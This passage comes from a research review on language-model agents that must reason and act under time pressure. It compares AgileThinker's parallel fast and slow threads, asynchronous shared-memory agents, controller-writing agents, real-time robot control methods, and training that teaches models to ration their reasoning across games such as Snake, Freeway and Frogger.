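In terms of Riemer and colleagues' bounds, V3 removes most of the regret from inaction because the agent rarely has to fall back on the default action. In earlier systems that paired fast and slow parts, the fast part either worked independently or had to wait for the slow part to finish. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) also avoids the wait. Its robot navigation system updates the fast planner with every token the slow model produces.

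### When the second thread helps

At 8,000 tokens per step, R1's reasoning did not improve the average score across the three games on the easy level, where the reactive agent scored 0.89 and AgileThinker scored 0.88. It helped a great deal on the hard level, where the reactive agent scored 0.15 and AgileThinker scored 0.50.

The next table shows the effect of time pressure at medium difficulty, again averaged across the games. The reactive agent's score stays the same because it never used more than 4,000 tokens per move.

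| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

AgileThinker did not score highest in every setting. In Snake, the planning agent scored 0.96 to AgileThinker's 0.83 at 32,000 tokens, and the reactive agent scored 0.48 to AgileThinker's 0.42 at 4,000. Wen and colleagues also repeated the test on the hard level with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both roles. AgileThinker beat the reactive agent by 0.55 to 0.42 at 8,000 tokens but trailed it by 0.39 to 0.42 at 4,000. A second thread seems to help most when the agent has too little time to finish a plan but enough to work out a useful part of one.

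Running a slow model alongside a fast one also helps only if the slow model has something useful to contribute. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) connected a reasoning model that takes about 1.5 seconds to respond with a fast model that reacts in milliseconds. The slow model's reasoning was passed on either as text or as internal signals. The signals helped only in games where the text helped too, so the value of the reasoning mattered more than how it reached the fast model. Using text and signals together could lower the score, by 96% in the game RoadRunner.

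### Conclusions that outlast the position

The Snake game in which the planning agent hit a wall shows why old reasoning can still help. R1's moves came too late, but its reasoning also included a warning to leave the nearest food for later. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and crashed three steps later. In AgileThinker, V3 had both R1's warning and the snake's current position, and it turned towards safer food.

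R1's list of moves was useless by then because it started from a cell the snake had already left. But the warning depended on the obstacles, the snake's length and how long the food would last, so it was still correct.

In Freeway, we can calculate how long a conclusion remains valid. On one of the sample boards, the only car in lane 5 has speed 4 and covers the cells from −35 to −24 at turn 10. By the rule of motion, it will block the player's column on turns 16, 17 and 18. If R1 computes this from the board at turn 10, V3 can still use the result at turn 14, unless a new car has entered the lane.

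Some systems give the slow model only decisions that should last for a while. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), a planner writes each general instruction in the background while a fast controller carries out the previous one. An outdated observation can therefore affect the next instruction, but not the controller's individual movements.

Wen and colleagues support their explanation with examples of play, but they did not separately test which kinds of conclusion stay useful. A variant with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash does show that finished plans can help even when they are old. Gemini hides its reasoning, so the reactive model could read only the planner's final output. In Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, the two models together scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the reactive model alone and 0.05 for the planner alone. At 16,000 tokens and above, they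 did no better than the planner alone.

### Dividing time and computation

AgileThinker's performance also depends on when V3 starts. In games that advanced every 8,000 tokens, the researchers gave V3 between 500 and 8,000 of those tokens. With 500, V3 had too little time to use R1's reasoning and choose a good move, but with too many, it started before R1 had written much and sat idle after choosing. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the most V3 would write without a limit.

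A slow model forced to stop early is a poor substitute for a quick one. When the researchers cut R1 off at 4,000 tokens and made it act at every step, it averaged only 0.01 because it usually had no move ready.

AgileThinker runs two models at once, which takes more computation than running one. To measure the effect of this extra computation, Wen and colleagues made the two threads take turns, so that together they produced tokens no faster than a single model. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake. It still beat both single-model agents in every game, so most of its advantage came from how it divided the work.

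The token clock leaves out the time V3 needs to read R1's growing reasoning at every step. The researchers also ran the games by the wall clock, at six minutes per step.

| Agent | Snake | Freeway | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker therefore keeps its advantage when reading takes time, though the advantage is small in Snake. But the test ran at six minutes per step, so it provides little evidence about play at human speed, which in Snake is several moves a second. The agents also received exact positions as text, so they didn't have to work out what was on a screen.

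### Threads that share a memory

Threads can avoid rereading by sharing the model's internal memory. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* with a framework called AsyncLLM, which runs several copies of one model at the same time. Each copy writes to its own block of memory and can use the others' blocks without processing the text again.

One experiment ran slow reasoning alongside fast action in ViZDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom made for research. A background thread chooses an instruction, such as turning right until the player is aiming at the rightmost enemy. A faster routine converts this into an action for each frame. The instruction includes a stopping condition, so it can stay useful for many frames.

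Yakushev and colleagues compared AsyncLLM with two other agents that used the same model, one that wrote a short paragraph of reasoning before every action and one that chose each action in a single pass through the network. Each agent played 100 episodes in each of two scenarios. AsyncLLM reacted much faster than the agent that reasoned first and kept the benefit of reasoning. The researchers present this only as evidence of a basic ability, since other methods may play these scenarios better. They also let the agent design its own threads, which worked well at first when the task was to collect health packs but less well when it was to fight through a corridor.

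A second test used 34 tasks in which an agent watched the logs of a running program for faults such as memory leaks. An agent that read the whole log before answering got 21 right. AsyncLLM got 19 right and answered after seeing 55% of the log on average. A third agent, which reasoned about each part of the log in turn and could answer early, got 16 right after seeing 59%. The scores differ by only a few tasks, but AsyncLLM needed less than half as many passes through the network as the agent that read everything.

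Running the fast routine and the background thread on one processor slows each slightly. In a speed test, the larger model in these experiments generated 96 tokens a second with one thread and 169 with two, or about 85 each. The fast routine would lose far more speed if the two had to take turns.

### Thinking during a conversation

People speak more slowly than language models write, so a voice agent can reason while it listens. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a program that interrupts the model's reasoning whenever new words arrive, adds them and lets the model continue. In one example, a user mentions the weather in Denver early in a long question. The agent looks up the forecast and starts reporting it three seconds before the user finishes. In 20 live test conversations, the average wait for an answer fell by 19%. It fell by 49% when the important word came early in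 the request.

Faster answers were not necessarily better. A language model judge preferred the answers of agents that reasoned during the conversation, but an independent judge preferred the same agents without this reasoning, for all seven models tested. The researchers then trained a model on tasks with answers they could check, and its success rate rose from 48% to about 73%. The tasks included arithmetic questions whose last number comes late, to teach the model when to wait. An agent that calculates too early is working from an incomplete question, which is the opposite problem from relying on a stale conclusion.

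*GPTNT* tests conversation under a deadline. One model can see and handle a bomb, and the other has the defusal manual. Both run at the same time, so one can reason while the other acts. Five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each played both roles on ten bombs with three or four puzzles. No model defused a bomb while the clock ran continuously. When the clock stopped while the models wrote, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one each. Ten pairs of people, talking aloud against a running clock, defused an average of 2.8 of the ten bombs.

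On simpler bombs with one puzzle, the models' average success rate was 9.5% with the clock running and 24.4% with it paused. The difference was largest for a puzzle in which the player cycles through letters to find a word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved it in 20% of attempts with the clock running and in all attempts with it paused. It made about 44 clicks per attempt in the paused game but only 34 before time ran out in the live one.

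Even with the clock paused, the models failed on about three-quarters of the simpler bombs, so slowness was not their only problem. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because in early trials it used more than 4,000 tokens per turn, which took about a minute. The live results therefore show how much time models lose even without long reasoning.

### Programs that act between thoughts

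A slow model can also write a program to act for it. This worked well in Freeway when Wen and colleagues tried it with R1, scoring 0.94 at 32,000 tokens per step and 0.96 at 16,000. On the hard level at 8,000 tokens, the approach narrowly beat AgileThinker, 0.53 to 0.51. The program could search every useful sequence of moves because the player can be in only a few places on each turn. At 4,000 tokens and medium difficulty, the score fell to 0.35, probably because R1 took too long to write the program.

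The programs did much worse in the other games. In Snake, they never scored above 0.23 at medium difficulty. One program searched only five moves ahead, so it could not detect a trap further away. In Overcooked, one program based its choices on little besides what the cook was holding. If the cook had an onion and all the pots were full, the cook stood still instead of putting the onion down and serving the soup. The programs also had different priorities, so when R1 replaced one with another, the cook could abandon one job for another and then switch back.

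Newer models seem to write more useful programs. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol write short controller programs while it played browser games. A call to the model took about 6.1 seconds, but a controller could read the screen and act every 0.4 seconds for up to two minutes. The controller returned control to the model when it finished, when it met something it could not handle, or when the screen changed completely.

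Across 120 games running in real time, this agent succeeded in 68.6% of attempts, compared with 38.3% for VISTA, a system that gets at most one action from each call to the same model. In games where doing nothing is dangerous, the rates were 62.5% and 16.7%. The new agent also led with the clock paused, by 73.1% to 56.1%. Both agents were limited to 100 calls per attempt, and a controller could fit many more actions into those calls. More than half of the new agent's real-time lead may therefore have come from taking more actions per call rather than from speed.

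Zhao and colleagues found that the model normally waited while a controller ran, and the two overlapped for only about 3% of the model's computing time. Each period of thinking still produces a procedure that can respond to many new observations.

In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) measured how much of the loss from slowness such programs can recover. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 100 small games that require quick reactions.

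| Condition | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Real time | 9% |
| Real time, with permission to write code | 31% |
| Slowed down 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

In one game, the player has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Astra wrote a script that recognised each key by its appearance and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The script served as a general rule for finding keys because it did not depend on where they had been when Astra wrote it. Writing code recovered about a third of the difference between the live and paused games. Asking Astra to reason more had almost no effect in real time, raising its pass rate from 8% at low effort to 9%.

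### Robots that compute the next movements while making the last

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models compute their movements in batches. If a robot finishes one batch before it has computed the next, it has to stop and wait. *FutureRTC* (2026) explains that starting the next computation early can avoid this pause, but the new movements are then based on an older observation.

*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that takes four control steps to compute each batch of 12 movements.

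1. At step 5, the robot takes a picture and starts computing movements for steps 5 to 16.
2. It makes movements 5 to 8 from the previous batch while it waits.
3. The new batch arrives in time for step 9. Its first four movements are already too late, so the robot discards them.
4. The robot makes movements 9 to 16, all of which the model chose from the picture taken at step 5.

The last of these movements comes 11 steps after the picture it is based on. The new batch may also not fit the movement already under way, so the robot can jerk when it switches.

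*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) addresses the jerks between batches of movements. Its method computes each new batch in the background, estimates the delay from recent ones, and makes the batch consistent with the movements the robot will make in the meantime. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) builds this consistency into the model during training. The risk is that the robot continues its old movement when it should change direction, like a bold agent in Tileworld.

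Qu and colleagues instead train the model to predict what its internal description of the scene will be when the new batch starts. Their method, JEPA-Tuner, therefore covers changes in the surroundings as well as in the robot's position, whereas VLASH predicts only the position. They compared the methods on simulated tasks with two robot models, SmolVLA and the larger π₀.₅. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for delays of 5, 10 and 15 control steps.

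| Method | SmolVLA: 5 | 10 | 15 | π₀.₅: 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new batch | 77.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 | 94.5 | 73.5 | 32.4 |
| Match earlier movements (learned in training) | 64.5 | 61.1 | 58.3 | 94.5 | 74.4 | 34.6 |
| VLASH | 76.3 | 72.0 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 45.7 | 22.2 |
| JEPA-Tuner | 77.3 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 95.8 | 85.4 | 58.2 |

Prediction brings little benefit at a delay of five steps, where simply switching works about as well as the new method, but it makes a large difference at 15 steps. The robots also made more movements from each batch at the longer delay, which may partly explain why every method did worse there. With π₀.₅, VLASH did worse than simple switching, unlike in Tang and colleagues' own tests, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and its training.

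The researchers also controlled a robot arm in Minnesota from a computer in New York, with a delay of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. The arm had to put a cube in the right part of a tray. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with JEPA-Tuner and 65% with simple switching. When it also had to choose between two cubes, the success rates were 60% and 45%. With 20 attempts per method, each difference is only three attempts. The arm moved most smoothly when the model was trained to match earlier movements, but it then succeeded in only 55% of attempts on each task.

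A robot can also vary how often it recomputes. *React When You Need To* (2026) points out that recomputing often can make the robot's movements unstable, while recomputing rarely makes it slow to respond to changes. It proposes that the robot wait a long time between computations while little has changed around it, and recompute early when it detects a significant change.

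## Can an agent learn when to think and when to act?

AgileThinker's designers chose in advance how many tokens its fast thread could use. An agent could instead learn from experience how long to think in each situation. Current models often misjudge how long to think. In *Realtime-Bench*, the AI judge attributed 19% of the failures with the clock running to models that did not fit their reasoning to the time available. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds per move, then kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds over its first move. Three models that always answer quickly almost never failed this way, but they were more likely than the others to act when they should have waited, or vice versa.

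### Habits from a waiting world

One likely cause is training in which thinking takes no time. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple learning agents instead of language models. Each agent received a task with a deadline and chose one of five ways of deliberating. The slower ways were more accurate. One agent trained in a world where deliberation took time, and another trained in an otherwise identical world where it was instantaneous. The researchers then tested both agents in the world where deliberation took time.

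| In training, deliberation was | Chose the slowest mode | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consuming | 21.2% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Instantaneous | 93.6% | 79.0% | 16.1% |

When the agents faced a chain of tasks, overthinking the early ones also left less time for later ones. The agent whose thinking took no time during training ran out of time in 88.9% of these tests, compared with 3.7% for the agent whose thinking did take time. The task is artificial, but this was the only difference between the two agents.

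### Training while the world moves

Schneider and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to ration its reasoning. The model attempted each game several times, and training reinforced what it did in the more successful attempts. The researchers changed the usual procedure in three ways.

1. The model practised in games that kept running while it reasoned.
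2. Each new state of the game entered the model's context as soon as it appeared, even in the middle of its reasoning. In the usual arrangement, the model sees a new state only after it acts. A model planning to step into a lane could now see a car approaching and change its mind.
3. The games sped up gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens per step, and every 40 training steps the researchers shortened this interval by a fixed proportion.

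If the final interval is 50 tokens, each reduction is about 20%. The model then has about 283 tokens per step halfway through the 640 steps of training.

The agent trained on three versions of Frogger and three of Snake. In one Frogger task, the frog had to visit three numbered tiles in order before crossing the road. In one Snake task, the snake had to eat boulders and avoid apples. The researchers kept one task per game out of training. The unseen Frogger task was to cross the road and return to the starting cell, and the unseen Snake task was to eat five numbered items in order.

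They compared the new method with four others based on the same model. The first trained the model in games that waited for it to act. The second trained it under time pressure with budget forcing, which cut off its reasoning at the end of each step and made it act. The third was a reactive model that learned to give an action without reasoning. The fourth was AgileThinker, which started from the model trained in the games that waited.

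At 400 tokens per step, the new method and budget forcing did about equally well. The table shows how much reward each method lost when the interval fell to 50 tokens.

| Method | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 18% | 31% |
| Budget forcing | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Training in waiting games | At least 97% | At least 97% |

The reactive model lost nothing as the games sped up, because it never used the extra time, but its reward was low throughout.

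### What each change contributed

The researchers added the three changes one at a time in Snake to separate their effects. A reward of 1 means the snake completed the task.

| Training | Familiar: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | Unseen: 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting games | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + Moving games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
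| + New states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + Gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in moving games made the largest difference at 50 tokens, raising the reward on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Gradually increasing the speed raised that reward from 0.60 to 0.85 but added only 0.03 on the unseen task, so most of what the model learned from this change at 50 tokens did not carry over.

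Showing the model new states during its reasoning helped most at 200 tokens, even though observations go out of date sooner in a faster game. A model trained at high speed from the start may learn to answer so briefly that few new states arrive while it reasons. The researchers always added the changes in the same order, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation or show the effect of gradually increasing the speed alone.

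### How the models failed

The researchers also counted how many games of the unseen Frogger task ended in a logic error (a bad move) and how many ended in a real-time error (a car hit the frog before the model acted).

| Method | Tokens per step | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting games | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Waiting games | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Budget forcing | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
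| Budget forcing | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| New method | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| New method | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

Budget forcing did slightly better than the new method at 400 tokens, but at 200 it won only 27.8% of games, compared with 91.8% for the new method. Some decisions in this task probably need more than 200 tokens of reasoning. A model under budget forcing has to move anyway, while the new method lets the frog stay put for another step. This may also explain the difference during training. On the familiar Frogger tasks, logic errors fell only from 60% of games to 50% under budget forcing, but from 40% to nearly zero under the new method.

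The analysis covers only Frogger, where waiting can be safe. A moving snake has less opportunity to wait, so the balance of errors could differ.

The researchers ended each training schedule at the speed they planned to test, so a different version of the model apparently played at each speed. The tests therefore don't show whether one model could adjust to several speeds, or to a sudden increase in speed during a game. The clock counted only the tokens the model wrote, so reading new states took no game time. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model in simple games, and that nobody can slow down the physical world to train a robot gradually.

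### Why AgileThinker did poorly

AgileThinker averaged 18% of the possible reward on the unseen tasks, the same as the model trained in waiting games. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, it had usually beaten agents with a single thread. Schneider and colleagues attribute the difference to AgileThinker's fixed division between thinking and acting and its lack of training under time pressure, but the tests also differed in other ways.

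AgileThinker originally combined two large DeepSeek models. Wen and colleagues had avoided other open models because those models' overall performance was too poor to show clear differences between designs. Here, a 4-billion-parameter model had to fill both roles, and it had not been trained to act on another thread's unfinished reasoning.

The two studies also used very different time scales. AgileThinker's fast thread had already performed poorly with 500 tokens per step in Wen and colleagues' tests, and Schneider and colleagues' slowest games allowed only 400. Schneider and colleagues' result shows that AgileThinker doesn't work well with a small, untrained model at these speeds. A fairer test of the design would use threads that had both been trained in moving games.

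### A network that decides how long to plan

A separate program can also decide when an agent should think. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, used a planner that searches through possible continuations of a game and chooses better moves the longer it runs. They trained a small network, called a gate, to decide whether the planner should search for one, two, three or four frames. During the search, the agent plays the planner's first guess, which takes about two milliseconds to produce. The search starts from the state these quick moves will lead to.

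The gate largely avoids the regress of metareasoning because its decision takes far less computation than the search. The table compares the gate with the best fixed planning time in three games.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |

The planner ran the same number of simulations per frame in every case, so the gate improved performance by choosing when to plan longer, without using more computation overall. An agent that chose its planning times at random did much worse than an agent with any fixed planning time.

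The gate learned a different pattern in each game. In Pac-Man, the agent acted at once when a ghost was close and planned longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it acted at once on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement would do, and planned for longer on crowded ones. A rule such as "think harder when the situation is dangerous" would have suited Tetris but failed in Pac-Man, where a nearby ghost leaves little time to use the answer.

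Schneider and colleagues infer from the low error rates that their model divides its reasoning sensibly, but they don't give a comparable breakdown of how much it wrote in easy and difficult positions.

Muppidi and colleagues also ran the game and the planner on separate processors in real time, at about nine frames a second. Without further training, the gate worked about as well as it had in simulation. But the planner had a perfect simulator of each game, and the researchers had chosen the possible planning times by hand. The method would be harder to use where an agent has to learn how its world works.

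### Learning to live with deadlines and delays

Other researchers have trained models for fixed deadlines. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave a model a timer and rewarded it for correct answers within a time limit T. A late answer earned nothing. A correct answer that took time t earned a bonus proportional to

sin(πt/2T),

which rises as the model uses more of its time. With three-quarters of the usual time to answer difficult science questions, their 8-billion-parameter model finished 52% on time and got 36% right. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, finished 36% on time and got 20% right. Some of the improvement may come from earlier training on examples produced by larger models.

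These questions stay the same while the model thinks, as a chess position does while a player's clock runs. In a game that keeps changing while the model thinks, a bonus for using all the available time could teach it to give outdated answers.

Robots can learn to act well despite a delay whose length they don't choose. *TIC-VLA* (2026) trains a navigation robot with randomly chosen delays, so that its fast controller learns to use outdated output from a slow model. The controller also receives information about the delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses reward to adjust a robot's movements to the delay, while keeping the control rate fixed.

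### Writing rules between games

A slow model can also do all its reasoning before the next game begins. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a fast model that took about half a second. The slow model did better in five of six types of game when the games paused for it. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

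The researchers then used the slow model as a teacher. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions, and wrote general instructions. One instruction was to release the jump button in a Mario game before trying to jump again. Jev practised at full speed with draft instructions, and the teacher revised them. The researchers adopted new instructions only if they improved Jev's score on a separate set of games.

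After two rounds, Jev's average on new test games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the teacher during play. Practice was essential, since after one round the average was 19.35 with instructions that both models had tested, but only 13.08 with instructions based solely on past failures. The final instructions, unchanged, also raised the average of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05. With them, a larger version of StartLux also improved on average but did worse at two games.

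The teacher needed games it could pause and restart from saved positions, which would often be impossible in the physical world. The instructions also covered only the types of game the teacher had studied.

### Is reasoning always useful?

Schneider and colleagues claim that "reasoning is always useful" because both methods that trained reasoning under time pressure matched or beat the reactive model, even at 50 tokens per step. On familiar tasks, the new method's average reward was 33 percentage points higher than the reactive model's, and budget forcing's was 15 points higher.

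The difference was larger on unseen tasks, where the new method averaged 83% of the possible reward. The paper reports that the reactive model's reward fell by 28%, which is consistent with the paper's other averages only if it means 28 percentage points, from about 56% to 28%. The reactive model had learned responses to familiar tasks, but the reasoning model could also work out what a new task required.

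Both models started with the same knowledge and trained on the same games, but the one that could reason during play did better. This is good evidence against the view that only prior knowledge helps in a fast-changing world.

But the model learned to ration its reasoning in training, so that ability was prior knowledge too. The model from the waiting games could also reason, and it made no logic errors in the Frogger test, but it never won at 50 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than a fast model when the games kept running. Reasoning during play helped only models that could finish enough of it in time.

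Pan and colleagues also show that a fast model can improve a great deal without reasoning longer during play if it is given general rules that a slower model worked out beforehand. Schneider and colleagues didn't give their reactive model any such rules, so their tests don't show how much good instructions could reduce its disadvantage.

The word "always" also goes beyond the speeds they tested. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, a model would have to write 3,000 tokens a second to produce 50 per frame. It could let many frames pass while it reasoned, as the frog does when it waits, but only if the default action was safe for that long. At a high enough speed, the model could not write even one token before it had to act, so its reasoning would not affect what happened.
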